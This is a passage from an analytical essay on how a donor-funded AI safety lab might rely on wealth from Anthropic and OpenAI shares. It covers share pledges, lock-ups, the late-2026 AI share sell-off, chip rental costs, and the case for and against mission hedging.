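| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public Benefit Fund | 846.8 million | $70 billion | Anthropic | No timetable announced |
| Employee pledges and company match | About 800 million (estimate) | $66 billion | Each employee, then whoever receives the gift | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Founders' pledge | About 1.35 billion | $112 billion | Each founder | Part from about May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |

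The Public Benefit Fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic owns outright. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* reports that Anthropic chose this form over a charity because it allows more kinds of giving, such as direct payments to people whose jobs AI has affected. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political contributions.

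The fund isn't a charity, so it gives the public less protection. A charity's directors must use its assets for charitable purposes, and a state attorney general can sue them if they don't. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must consider more than investors' profits, but they could presumably change their plans for the fund. If Anthropic went bankrupt, creditors could probably claim any cash in the fund, since the company owns it. Anthropic has promised to publish the fund's governance rules, which could provide stronger safeguards.

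The fund could grow much faster than Anthropic's share price. For every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a baseline, the board may add another 2 percent of the shares. The baseline is reportedly the $83 listing price, so the first milestone would be $124.50. If the board then added the full 2 percent, the fund would have nearly 1.19 billion shares worth about $148 billion, more than double its value at the listing price. Anthropic hasn't explained how it will calculate later milestones. The second could be $166 if each step adds half the listing price, or $186.75 if each adds half the previous milestone.

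A donor-funded lab should be cautious about counting on this fund. Anthropic says its own AI safety research belongs in the business because it has both commercial and public value. It created the fund for other work, and has mentioned large donations to traditional nonprofits as one possibility. A grant to an outside lab is possible, but Anthropic has not promised one.

Employees are more promising donors for a lab because each can choose what to support. The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* reported that about half of Anthropic's staff take part in its matching programme. If a longer-serving employee donates 1,000 shares, the company adds 3,000, making the total gift worth $332,000 at the listing price. For employees whose offer letters came on or after 17 May 2024, the company adds one share for each share they give, according to Protos'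 *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret*.

Employees donated some of these shares in August 2026, and Anthropic issued about 28 million matching shares in October, at a cost of $2 billion. But most of the pledged shares can't be donated until employees are allowed to transfer them. The table's estimate of 800 million shares comes from TechCrunch's figures, which put employees' pledges at $23 billion and the company's match at $53 billion when the shares traded at about $95.

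With some 5,300 employees, Anthropic may have more than 2,600 people in the programme. If a lab received equal gifts of Anthropic shares from that many donors, its Herfindahl index would be about 0.0004 when calculated by donor, but 1 when calculated by source of wealth, because all the income would in effect come from one company. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told KSL that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder, and that he expected midsize donors to play a large role. Having many such donors would help a lab if one of them lost interest, but much less if Anthropic got into trouble.

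Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their shares, which is the largest of the three amounts and the least certain. The prospectus calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled the amounts, timing or recipients of their gifts. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that they could give to working charities, private foundations or donor-advised funds. The pledge's dollar value depends on the share price. In the two Fortune headlines, the same 80 percent was worth nearly $80 billion in late October, at the price in Anthropic's last private funding round, and $112 billion four weeks later, at the listing price.

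### Early investors who fund AI safety

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, whose foundation supports much of the AI safety field, were early investors in Anthropic. KSL reported that a spokesperson told the New York Times they moved their stake to a nonprofit in 2025 so they would not personally profit from it. They have not named the nonprofit.

This is a firmer commitment than the Anthropic founders' pledge. If the nonprofit is a charity, the couple can't ordinarily take the shares back, whatever happens to their own finances. But outsiders don't know how many shares it holds, who sits on its board or whether it plans to sell, so a lab hoping for a grant can't tell how much money there is or whom to ask.

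The growth in AI wealth is already affecting the couple's other giving. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker they founded, raised its commitment to GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, to $1 billion. Coefficient said it expected to have considerably more money for this kind of work in future. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said Coefficient might grow a lot, partly because it wanted to spend faster. These announcements don't set aside any money for a frontier lab, which would have to compete with malaria prevention and animal welfare for the same funds.

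LawZero was set up to avoid commercial pressure, but two of its donors have links to AI companies. Coefficient Giving's founders invested early in Anthropic, and Nvidia sells chips to AI companies. These links make LawZero's donors less varied than they look, though it can still do independent research.

### From paper value to a lab's bank account

Paper value is the number of unsold shares held times the latest price. Suppose a new lab spends $1 billion a year, and on the day Anthropic lists, one of Anthropic's founders promises the lab $1 billion in shares, or about 12 million shares at $83 each. On paper, this covers a year of spending, but several steps remain before the lab can use it to pay bills.

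The first is the lock-up, a period after a listing in which existing holders cannot sell their shares. Anthropic's founders agreed to a lock-up of up to 365 days, which could end a little earlier if the company publishes its third-quarter 2027 results before then. They can sell some shares after about 180 days. According to Boston 25 News' *A glossary to help understand what happens in an initial public offering*, holders of "substantially" all the company's other stock agreed to a 180-day lock-up.

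Employees can sell some shares sooner. Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that they could sell 10 percent on the day of the listing and can sell another 35 percent after the first quarterly results. After that they must use a trading plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, and many must wait 60 days between making the plan and selling. An employee who decides in June to help a lab that is running out of money may therefore have nothing to give until August.

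Once the lock-up ends, someone still has to decide to sell. In the example, this is the founder, who may change their mind. At the OpenAI Foundation, it is the board, most of whose members also sat on OpenAI's board when the restructuring took effect. Anthropic decides for its own fund, and a sale by the fund would be financially much like issuing new shares and giving away the proceeds. A board that also needs to raise money for chips may prefer to delay selling.

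Holders have other reasons to delay selling. Many will expect the shares to be worth more next year, and a large sale by a founder can look like a loss of confidence. People with inside information can't legally trade on it, so directors who know about an unreleased model or an unpublished loss may have to wait until that information is public, which could easily add months.

Selling 12 million shares of a listed company is itself simple. Shares in an unlisted company are harder to sell, because the holder has to find a private buyer or wait for the company to organise a sale. Anthropic organised one in April 2026 at $25.91 a share, less than a third of the listing price seven months later. OpenAI was unlisted at the end of 2025, so the $167 billion figure for the foundation's holding was an estimate, and it was unclear whether buyers would pay that much for all of it.

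A listing would let the OpenAI Foundation sell its shares only gradually. US securities rules limit a controlling shareholder's open-market sales in any three months to 1 percent of the company's shares or one week's average trading volume, whichever is greater. At 1 percent every three months, a 26 percent stake would take six and a half years to sell. The foundation could sell faster through a formal public offering, but it would need the company's cooperation.

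Large sales also push the price down. Traders often estimate the effect with a rule of thumb:

price fall ≈ typical daily price move × √(shares sold ÷ shares traded per day)

Suppose 100 million Anthropic shares change hands each day and the price typically moves 4 percent a day. Selling the founder's 12 million shares would lower the price by 4 × √0.12, or about 1.4 percent. Selling all 846.8 million shares in the Public Benefit Fund would lower it by nearly 12 percent, which could cut the fund's $70 billion paper value by up to $8 billion. This square-root rule is unreliable for so large a sale, and the true effect could be worse. The fund would be trying to sell almost as many shares as the 980 million involved in Anthropic's record listing.

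Donors who wait for the lock-up to end may be selling at the same time as other holders. According to a schedule from Anthropic's prospectus, published in Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, up to 3 billion shares could become available at once, either after the first-quarter results for 2027 or 180 days after the prospectus. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that even the expectation of such sales could lower the share price.

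Shareholders normally lose votes as they sell shares, which can make founders hold on to shares they have promised to charity. Anthropic and OpenAI have largely removed this obstacle. Anthropic's founders each keep a say over the special share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote as long as they retain 2 percent of the shares they held at the listing. They could give away the promised 80 percent without losing that say. The Public Benefit Fund's shares carry no votes until the fund sells them, when they become ordinary voting shares, according to thezvi. The OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's directors through special rights that are separate from its 26 percent stake, and *Our structure* mentions no minimum shareholding to keep those rights.

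Anthropic's employees have a separate class of shares that carries votes on certain special matters but no claim on profits. According to thezvi, they hold these shares almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. A pledge can therefore give an employee influence over the company before any charity receives money.

The last step, making the grant, can take a long time. If the founder gives shares to a donor-advised fund, the fund's sponsor can sell them without paying tax on the gain, but the money may then sit in the account indefinitely. A foundation has to assess the lab and agree on terms, which may be slow if it is large and has little experience of giving. Kumar Garg, who runs the nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches donors with scientific projects, told KSL that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". The historian Benjamin Soskis said that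 few technology executives had "actually managed to empty the safe", although he expected AI donors to feel more urgency than earlier ones.

If the lock-up lasts 12 months, the decision and sale take two, and the grant takes four, the lab gets its money 18 months after the promise. This is also the time allowed in earlier examples for replacing a dominant donor, so a lab that has just lost one could run out of cash while it waits. If its costs triple every year, as Anthropic's compute bill did in 2025, they will be about five times as high after 18 months. The $1 billion that would have covered a year's costs on the day of the listing will then cover about ten weeks, assuming the shares still sell for $83.

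## What a fall in AI share prices does to donors and to the lab's costs

Anthropic went public during a steep fall in AI share prices. Shares in Nvidia, whose chips most labs train on, had reached a record on 6 October 2026. By 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Nvidia's had fallen 47.5 percent and the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite had fallen 17.9 percent, according to Bomey's *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (2026). A donor who had set aside Nvidia shares to pay for a lab would have lost nearly half the lab's budget in just over six weeks.

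Anthropic's share price moved sharply in both directions. It closed its first day at $97.17, 17 percent above the listing price (The National, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut*, 2026). On 25 November The Irish Times reported a price just under $75. The shares then rose 11 percent on 27 November and 16 percent on the next trading day (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher*, 2026). They closed at $121.04 on 3 December (UA.News, *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq debut*).

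The table applies these prices to the 846.8 million shares in Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund and to the 12 million shares that the founder in the earlier example promised to a lab.

| Date (2026) | Price per share | Public Benefit Fund | Founder's promised shares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18 November, listing price | $83.00 | $70.3 billion | $1.00 billion |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | $82.3 billion | $1.17 billion |
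| 20 November, close | $88.91 | $75.3 billion | $1.07 billion |
| 25 November, during trading | just under $75 | about $63.5 billion | $0.90 billion |
| 1 December, close | $110.76 | $93.8 billion | $1.33 billion |
| 3 December, close | $121.04 | $102.5 billion | $1.45 billion |

The fund lost about $19 billion of paper value in four trading days and gained about $39 billion in the next five.

Nobody had to sell at the low of $73.85, which CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* gives for 25 November. The fund had announced no sales, and a lock-up prevented the founders from selling. HeadTopics' *Anthropic closes first day at $97.17 after record $1.5 trillion IPO* reports that earlier investors had paid an average of $11.50 a share, so even at the low their shares were worth more than six times that. The lab is in more danger than the donor, because if it had set its budget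 on the first day of trading, it would have been about $270 million short four trading days later.

A longer fall could come at a worse time, in 2027, when donors can first transfer most of their pledged shares. The National reported that the research firm PitchBook expects that to be the weakest year in its forecast for Anthropic.

Nvidia recovered less than Anthropic. On 1 December it was about 34 percent below its record, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026), and would have to rise by about half to regain it. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, was much closer to its record, within 5.3 percent, according to CNA's *Nvidia and other AI stocks recover more of their losses*.

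### Why AI shares fell

Investors disagree about the cause of the fall. The cause matters to a lab because some causes make nearly all AI donors poorer at once, while others hurt only a few.

One explanation for the fall in AI share prices is regulation. In the midterm elections of 3 November, voters backed limits on data centres. Two days later the Nasdaq fell 5.5 percent and AMD, which competes with Nvidia, fell 17.3 percent, according to Stanciuc's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Such limits would hurt most AI companies, and therefore most donors whose wealth depends on them. But the timing is a little odd, because the Dow Jones index of large companies rose 3 percent on the day after the election.

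Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November over a scandal about his private life, and the board reinstated him on 23 November. Nvidia's shares rose 31 percent that day, Business Today reported, so investors cared whether he stayed. But the scandal and resignation can't explain the whole fall in Nvidia's shares. By 25 November the company had lost more than $2 trillion in value since its October peak, less than $1 trillion of it since the scandal broke, according to Bomey's *Stocks sink as Jensen Huang sugar high fades* (2026).

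The Irish Times reported that Derek Halpenny of the bank MUFG called Huang's return "a sideshow to the real issue", which he thought was higher interest rates. Higher rates make it more expensive to borrow money for data centres and reduce what investors will pay today for profits they expect many years from now. But on 1 December, AI shares rose even though the interest rate on ten-year US government debt jumped from 4.93 to 5.06 percent. One day is weak evidence, but rates probably don't fully explain the movements in AI share prices either.

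A related worry is how much AI companies have borrowed. Bonds issued in April by CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, traded at about 72 cents on the dollar on 25 November, according to Hindustan Times' *Wall Street Can’t Seem to Find Its Footing in the Chaos*. When Huang returned and Nvidia's shares jumped, the extra interest that lenders demanded from large companies barely changed, which suggests they were worried about something other than Huang. Nvidia's shares had also been falling for about a month before either the election or the scandal, so concern about debt and spending fits the timing better.

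If debt is the main cause of the fall in AI share prices, the risk to a donor-funded lab is greater. Nvidia finances some of the companies that buy its chips, so a shortage of credit can spread from one AI company to the next. Nvidia's leadership crisis had a narrower effect. On the day Huang resigned, AMD and the chip designer Broadcom rose because investors thought they would win business from Nvidia, and Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft also rose, according to CNA's *Global AI stocks sink as Nvidia CEO's exit deepens sector concerns*.

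### Why more donors may not help

Suppose ten donors each supply a tenth of a lab's income, and each gives in proportion to their wealth. How much the total swings depends on how volatile each fortune is and how closely the fortunes move together. If s is the volatility of each fortune (the standard deviation of its yearly percentage change), n is the number of donors, and r is the correlation between any two fortunes, then:

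total volatility = s × √(1/n + (1 − 1/n) × r)

A correlation of 0 means the donors' fortunes are unrelated, and 1 means they move exactly together. The 1/n term covers each donor's own luck, which averages out as the lab adds donors. The other term covers what the donors have in common, which adding donors doesn't remove.

If s is 60 percent, which is plausible for a fortune in one company's shares, total volatility with ten unrelated donors is 60 × √0.1, or 19 percent. If the donors' correlation is 0.8, it rises to 60 × √0.82, or 54 percent, which is hardly better than the 60 percent for a single donor. With a thousand such donors, it would still be about 54 percent.

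The same formula works for donors of different sizes, with the lab's Herfindahl index in place of 1/n. The lab with one 70 percent donor and three 10 percent donors has an index of 0.52. If its donors' fortunes are unrelated, its volatility is 43 percent, more than double that of the lab with ten equal donors. At a correlation of 0.8, the volatilities are 57 and 54 percent, so the lab with ten donors is almost as exposed to a crash.

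Finding donors whose wealth doesn't depend on AI does help. If five of the ten donors had fortunes that were just as volatile but unrelated to AI or to each other, total volatility would fall from 54 to 31 percent.

The correlation of 0.8 between donors' fortunes is an assumption. Nobody can measure it well, because Anthropic's shares had traded for only two weeks by early December and OpenAI was still unlisted. The donors' holdings give a rough idea of it. The fortunes of any two Anthropic employees who keep their wealth in the company have a correlation close to 1. Dustin Moskovitz's fortune from Facebook, now Meta, and Eric Schmidt's from Google are probably less closely linked, although Google's parent, Alphabet, owns part of Anthropic. Kyutai's backers in telecoms and shipping are probably the least exposed to AI.

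The sell-off suggests that a Meta or Google fortune is less exposed than an Nvidia one. On 5 November, when Nvidia fell 9.3 percent, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet each fell between 2 and 4 percent. All five fell together, but a donor who loses 3 percent can keep giving. Mark Haefele of the bank UBS expects investors to distinguish more between established companies with strong finances and those that depend on debt, Business Today reported. If he is right, technology fortunes could become less correlated, though a credit crisis could have the opposite effect because investors would sell whatever they can.

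The formula leaves out the donors' decisions. Some keep giving the same amount when their shares fall, at least for a while, and others stop before they need to.

### What two donors did after 2000

Anthropic's dip lasted about a week, which is too short to show how donors behave when their losses last. The fall in technology shares that began in 2000 lasted more than two years.

The David and Lucile Packard Foundation, set up by a co-founder of Hewlett-Packard and his wife, kept most of its wealth in shares of Hewlett-Packard and its spin-off Agilent. Its assets fell 63 percent, from about $13 billion at the end of 1999 to about $4.8 billion at the end of 2002. Its grants fell from roughly $600 million in 2000 to roughly $200 million in 2003. In both of those years it gave away between 4 and 5 percent of the assets it had held at the end of the previous year, so its grantees eventually bore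 about the same proportional loss as the foundation.

The foundation could have kept giving $600 million a year for longer, because the legal payout rule for private foundations sets only a minimum. At that rate, $4.8 billion would have run out in eight years unless the foundation's investments recovered. A foundation that wants to last forever will usually cut its grants instead, and a lab should ask about this before relying on one.

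In September 1997 Ted Turner, the founder of CNN, pledged a fixed sum of $1 billion to United Nations causes, in ten yearly instalments of $100 million. Most of his wealth was in shares of Time Warner, the media company that had bought his business. He pointed out that his fortune had grown by about $1 billion in the previous nine months, so the gift left him no poorer than at the start of the year.

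Time Warner then merged with the internet company AOL, and between early 2000 and mid-2002 shareholders lost more than four fifths of their money. Turner slowed his payments. By 2006, when the original schedule had nearly run out, he had paid about $600 million. He finished paying the rest only in the 2010s.

This was a much better outcome for the United Nations than a broken pledge, and a charity with flexible programmes could adjust to it. A frontier lab would have more trouble, because if its costs triple every year, a payment that arrives a year late covers only a third as much of them as it would have on time.

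Turner's case also shows why it matters whether a donor promises dollars or shares. After an 80 percent fall, a donor who pledged $100 million has to sell five times as many shares to pay it, and may try to delay. A donor who pledged shares that were worth $100 million before the fall can easily keep the pledge, but the lab receives only $20 million. Anthropic's founders have promised a percentage of their shares, so the charities they choose will receive less if the price falls.

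### How far lower costs make up for it

Packard's grantees had to pay roughly the same rent and salaries after the crash as before. An AI lab might be luckier, because a slump that makes its donors poorer could also make computing cheaper.

Suppose a lab spends 70 percent of its budget on computing and the price of computing falls 40 percent. Its costs fall to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6, or 72 percent of what they were. If its endowment falls 60 percent at the same time, the endowment can pay for 0.40 ÷ 0.72, or about 56 percent of what it could before, instead of the 40 percent it could pay for if costs had not fallen.

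The saving helps, but the lab still has to give up almost half its work. To break even, its total costs would have to fall by the same percentage as the endowment, which would require computing to become 86 percent cheaper. A lab that spent a smaller share of its budget on computing would benefit less from the same fall in price.

Lower pay at rival companies might also help the lab. AI companies pay their researchers partly in shares, which are worth less in a slump. Suppose Anthropic offers a researcher a salary of $500,000 plus 10,000 of its shares. The offer would have been worth about $1.24 million at Anthropic's lowest share price in November and about $1.71 million at the closing price on 3 December. A donor-funded lab that pays only in cash would find the offer easier to match at the November price, though few researchers would choose an employer because of one week's share price.

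### What chips cost to rent in 2025 and 2026

Labs often rent their chips by the hour, so rental prices are a reasonable test of the example. Before the sell-off, rents were rising fast. The one-year contract price for Nvidia's H100, an older chip that many labs still use, rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). In six weeks that spring, the hourly price of the newer B200 rose from $2.31 to $4.95, according to the investor Tunguz, citing an index from the data company Ornn.

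Chip rents don't always follow share prices. SemiAnalysis noted that while rents were climbing in early 2026, the shares of several companies that rent out chips were near the bottom of their recent range. A donor who held those shares would have become poorer while the lab's computing became more expensive.

In November, chip rents and share prices did fall together. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of chips. According to 陳's Chinese-language summary of the report, an executive at a company that runs AI models for customers said that multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen 30 to 40 percent within weeks. Eugene Cheah, who runs the start-up Featherless AI, had just agreed to rents up to 20 percent below October's average. But Ornn's index for B200 chips rented on demand fell only 8.8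 percent between 8 and 24 November.

The 40 percent in the example therefore matches the largest fall anyone reported, a figure from one unnamed executive. With the 8.8 percent fall in the index, the lab's costs would have dropped by only about 6 percent. With that drop, an endowment of Nvidia shares at their 20 November low would have covered about 56 percent of what it had covered in early October, compared with 52.5 percent if rents had not changed.

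Some of the fall in compute prices had nothing to do with the sell-off. In November the US government tightened its rules on the use of advanced chips by Chinese companies. Data centres in Asia that had counted on Chinese customers began offering their spare capacity to American ones, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. The rental price of Nvidia's B300 chip fell 7 percent in less than a month, from $7.72 to $7.19 an hour. That was still 58 percent higher than a year earlier, so a lab that set its budget in late 2025 would still have been over budget.

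These prices are rough. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B300 at $10.85 an hour on 28 November, about 50% higher than the other estimate. It also reported that the B200's price rose that week. Companies negotiate most large contracts in private, so public indexes cover a small part of the market.

The cause of a crash affects whether computing gets cheaper. If customers buy fewer AI services, companies will probably rent fewer chips and rents should fall. If voters block new data centres, AI shares may fall while computing becomes scarcer. Higher interest rates could have a similar effect by making data centres more expensive to build. If the endowment falls 60 percent and the price of computing rises 20 percent, the lab's costs rise 14 percent and the endowment covers only 35 percent of what it did before.

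### Why fixed contracts delay the relief

Lower chip rents help the lab only with chips it has not already agreed to pay for. SemiAnalysis found that AI labs dominate rental contracts of four to five years, which let them reserve very large amounts of computing in advance. Chip owners like these contracts because they can borrow against the guaranteed payments, so they are unlikely to reduce the price later just because the market has fallen.

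Suppose the lab in the example has fixed contracts for 80 percent of its computing, and these expire evenly over four years. It rents the other 20 percent at the current price. Rents fall 40 percent today and stay there, and the endowment falls 60 percent and doesn't recover. The table compares the average for each year with levels before the fall.

| Year after the fall | Computing at the new price | Lab's costs | What the endowment covers |
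| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30% | 92% | 44% |
| 2 | 50% | 86% | 47% |
| 3 | 70% | 80% | 50% |
| 4 | 90% | 75% | 53% |
| 5 | 100% | 72% | 56% |

The lab loses 60 percent of its endowment immediately but gets the full saving on computing only in the fifth year. In the first year, when it has the least time to adjust, the saving is worth just 4 percentage points. By the fifth year, the boom may have returned and pushed rents back up.

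Anthropic, a large commercial lab, has the same problem. It has agreed to spend $70 billion on computing and infrastructure within the next 12 months, according to HeadTopics, and a fall in the rental price would not reduce any payments it had already fixed.

A lab can try to resell unused capacity, but buyers are harder to find in a slump. At one event for trading chip contracts, 59 percent of participants wanted to sell and only 23 percent wanted to buy, according to 陳, and some of the sellers were AI companies trying to pass on capacity they had already rented. Some contracts are more flexible, such as SpaceX's, which let Anthropic and Google cancel with 90 days' notice after an initial period. A lab with such a contract could have moved to a lower price within months.

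Short contracts, however, expose a lab to price rises and shortages. In early 2026, prices rose steeply for companies that rented chips on demand, and SemiAnalysis found that providers had no on-demand chips left. A lab without a long contract might have been unable to get the chips to train a model even if it had the money.

### When donors get richer

In a boom, donors have more to give, but chips and researchers cost more, so the lab's buying power rises less than share prices do.

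Suppose an endowment's paper value doubles in a year when computing becomes 70 percent more expensive, about as much as the B300 did between November 2025 and the end of October 2026. For the lab that spends 70 percent of its budget on computing, costs rise 49 percent, so the endowment can pay for 34 percent more work. If salaries and other costs also rise 50 percent, it can pay for only 22 percent more.

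A lab could avoid part of the increase by using older chips. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the typical on-demand price of the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 to $5.45 an hour, while the price of the oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06, according to Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026). But newer chips do more work per hour, so a higher rent doesn't always mean more expensive computing. A frontier lab also needs very large numbers of fast chips that work together, and it would struggle to keep up with competitors if it used old ones.

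Donors' shares can still rise in value much faster than a lab's costs. Anthropic's employees could sell shares for $25.91 in April 2026, and by 3 December the price was 4.7 times as high. Meanwhile, frontier labs were using more computing and paying more for it. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 was 3.8 times what it had been a year earlier. If costs kept rising at that pace, they would have multiplied by about 2.5 between April and December. The same shares would then pay for almost twice as much of a frontier lab's work in December as in April, although their paper value had risen almost fivefold.

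## Whether lab shares are the right asset for a counterweight to the boom

Some philanthropists think funding for AI safety should grow in a boom, as the value of Anthropic's shares did in 2026. If a boom makes AI more dangerous, a safety lab needs more money then, and AI shares would supply it. Most of the charitable wealth that could fund such a lab is already in AI shares, so the question is whether their owners should keep them.

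### Profiting from the problem

The economist Brigitte Roth Tran named this strategy mission hedging in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2017). Foundations usually either avoid companies whose activities they oppose or ignore the conflict and invest for the best return. Roth Tran argued that both kinds may hold too few shares in these companies. A foundation that fights lung cancer, for example, could hold more tobacco shares than an ordinary investor would. If smoking increases, the shares rise and the foundation has more money to fight it. The foundation has less money if smoking declines, but it also has less to do.

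Hauke Hillebrandt applied the idea to AI and other causes in *A generalized strategy of mission hedging*. His example is a $1 million climate endowment. It earns $50,000 in an ordinary portfolio whether warming is mild or severe. It earns $10,000 in oil shares if warming is mild and $60,000 if warming is severe, which averages $35,000 at equal odds. But he assumes that $1,000 buys 10 years of healthy life if warming is mild and 100 if it is severe. The endowment then buys an average of 3,050 healthy years with oil shares and 2,750 with the ordinary portfolio, even though the oil shares earn less on average.

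For AI, the argument holds only if a continuing boom makes AI more dangerous, greater danger makes safety money more useful, and lab shares pay most in a boom.

### A boom, a bust and a best plan

Suppose a foundation will spend all its money once it knows whether the AI boom has continued. Boom and bust are equally likely, and money is three times as useful in a boom. Utility is logarithmic, so doubling the foundation's money adds the same amount of good however much it starts with. Bets are fairly priced, so the foundation can gain a dollar in the boom by giving up a dollar in the bust.

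Let B be its wealth in the boom and S its wealth in the bust, both as multiples of its average wealth. It wants to maximise

½ × 3 × ln B + ½ × ln S, where ½B + ½S = 1

If the foundation has B in the boom and S in the bust, an extra dollar is worth 3/B in the boom and 1/S in the bust. The foundation should move money towards the boom until these values are equal, which happens when B is three times S. Since B and S must average 1, the best plan is 1.5 in the boom and 0.5 in the bust.

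Suppose lab shares end up at 1.8 times today's price in the boom and 0.2 times in the bust, while cash keeps its value. The foundation does best by putting 62.5 percent of its money in lab shares, which does as much good as having 14 percent more money and keeping it all in cash. If it puts everything in lab shares, the benefit falls to that of having 4 percent more money. So even if the whole argument for mission hedging is right, a foundation should not hold only lab shares.

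The result is sensitive to how quickly extra money becomes less useful. Logarithmic utility corresponds to a risk aversion of 1. With a risk aversion of 2, which some donors find plausible, the best plan is 1.27 in the boom and 0.73 in the bust, with only about a third of the foundation's money in lab shares.

Roth Tran derived a more general rule. If a foundation moves a dollar from one asset to another, the gain is

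average usefulness of money × difference in expected return + covariance (usefulness of money, difference in return)

The covariance term captures the benefit of having money arrive when a charity needs it most, which an investor who only wants profit has no reason to value. Roth Tran splits this term into a market-wide part and a company-specific part. Ordinary investors diversify to reduce company-specific risk, but a foundation may want more of it if the company does well when the problem the foundation works on gets worse.

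In the example, money has an average usefulness of 2, and the covariance between its usefulness and the return on lab shares is 0.8. Moving the foundation's first dollar from cash to lab shares is therefore as valuable as an extra return of 0.8 ÷ 2, or 40 percent. But the example assumes that danger and share prices always rise together. Michael Dickens, who writes about investing for charity, pointed out in *A preliminary model of mission-correlated investing* that Roth Tran's result shows foundations should hold more of these shares than a profit-seeker would, but not how many more.

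### Busts that are still dangerous

Share prices depend on interest rates, debt and expected profits, and they can fall while AI keeps getting more capable. Nvidia's shares lost about half their value in 2022, the year ChatGPT launched. The sell-off of November 2026 didn't make any existing model less capable. An AI disaster could make safety research more urgent and also cause a crash, because investors would expect lawsuits and strict regulation.

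The model therefore needs a third state, a bust that is still dangerous. Suppose half of all busts are dangerous and money is as useful in them as in a boom. Under the original plan, the foundation has 1.5 in the boom but only 0.5 in the dangerous bust. If it could bet on each state separately, it would want 1.2 in each of those two states and 0.4 in the harmless bust.

Lab shares can't provide this because they fall by the same amount in both kinds of bust. The foundation's best option with them is to hold only 25 percent of its money in lab shares, which gives it 1.2 in the boom and 0.8 in either bust. The table gives the best plan for other probabilities.

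| Chance that a bust is still dangerous | Wealth in the boom | Wealth in a bust | Portion in lab shares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1.50 | 0.50 | 62.5% |
| 25% | 1.33 | 0.67 | 42% |
| 50% | 1.20 | 0.80 | 25% |
| 75% | 1.09 | 0.91 | 11% |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% |

If half of busts are still dangerous, a foundation that held only lab shares would do only as much good as one that kept its money in cash and lost a quarter of it.

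Supporters of mission hedging can reply that dangerous busts are rare because frontier training needs so much capital. If investors stop supplying it, labs will have to train fewer large models. This seems right for a bust that lasts several years. It is less convincing for the first year or two, because a lab like Anthropic has large reserves and has already agreed to pay for years of computing capacity, which it might as well use.

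### Whether danger makes money more useful

Greater danger from AI doesn't make a donor's money do more good if other donors have already funded the best work. This is likely in an AI boom, because many donors who care about AI safety hold AI shares and would get richer at the same time.

Suppose the foundation supplies half of the money for AI safety and donors who hold only lab shares supply the other half. The field still does best with 1.5 in the boom and 0.5 in the bust. The other donors provide 0.9 in the boom and 0.1 in the bust, so the foundation should provide 0.6 and 0.4, which it can do with 25 percent of its money in lab shares instead of 62.5 percent. If the other donors supply more than 62.5 percent of the field's money, the foundation should hold no lab shares and would ideally bet against them.

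*When to diversify?*, an essay published soon after FTX collapsed, reached a similar conclusion. It estimated that a donor who cares only about AI risk might reasonably hold 20 percent of their portfolio in AI shares. But its main advice to most effective altruists was to avoid investments that other donors already hold, such as technology shares and cryptocurrencies.

The best reply is that many people with AI wealth won't spend it on AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation and Coefficient Giving, for example, also fund health work. A boom could make AI more dangerous without bringing in nearly enough money to deal with the danger. If so, a donor who is committed to AI safety has a better reason to hold AI shares.

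Higher computing costs in a boom need not change the lab's best plan. Each dollar buys less computing, but the lab also has less of it, so each unit is worth more. With logarithmic utility, these two effects cancel.

Gains on AI shares can also come too late to help. Hillebrandt warned that the usefulness of money might at first rise with share prices, then fall as the problem became too advanced to solve. He thought mission hedging might work for AI if progress was gradual, but also quoted a warning that "you cannot short the apocalypse". If AI becomes uncontrollable within a few months, a foundation may have record paper gains but no time to spend them. Donors who expect such fast progress have less reason to hold AI shares and more reason to spend now.

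### Backing the wrong lab

A boom may also make one lab's shares soar while another's collapse. Suppose there are two labs, and in a boom one's shares rise to 3.2 times today's price while the other's fall to 0.4 times. The average is still 1.8, so a foundation with 62.5 percent of its money split evenly between the two ends up with 1.5 times its starting money, as planned.

If it puts the same 62.5 percent in just one of them, it ends up with 2.38 if that lab wins and 0.63 if that lab loses. In half of all booms, it would have less money than if it had kept everything in cash, even though the winning lab's models would be just as dangerous.

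In the discussion of his essay, Hillebrandt proposed diversifying among the companies that might cause the problem. A foundation free to choose its investments can do this fairly easily. But the OpenAI Foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI, and Anthropic's founders and employees have pledged shares in Anthropic. If another company builds the most dangerous system, these donors could lose money while the need for safety research increases.

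Even a fund that held shares in every American lab wouldn't cover all the danger, which might come from a government project or from a model that a company gives away and earns little from. Competition between labs could also push prices so low that customers get most of the benefit and shareholders get very little.

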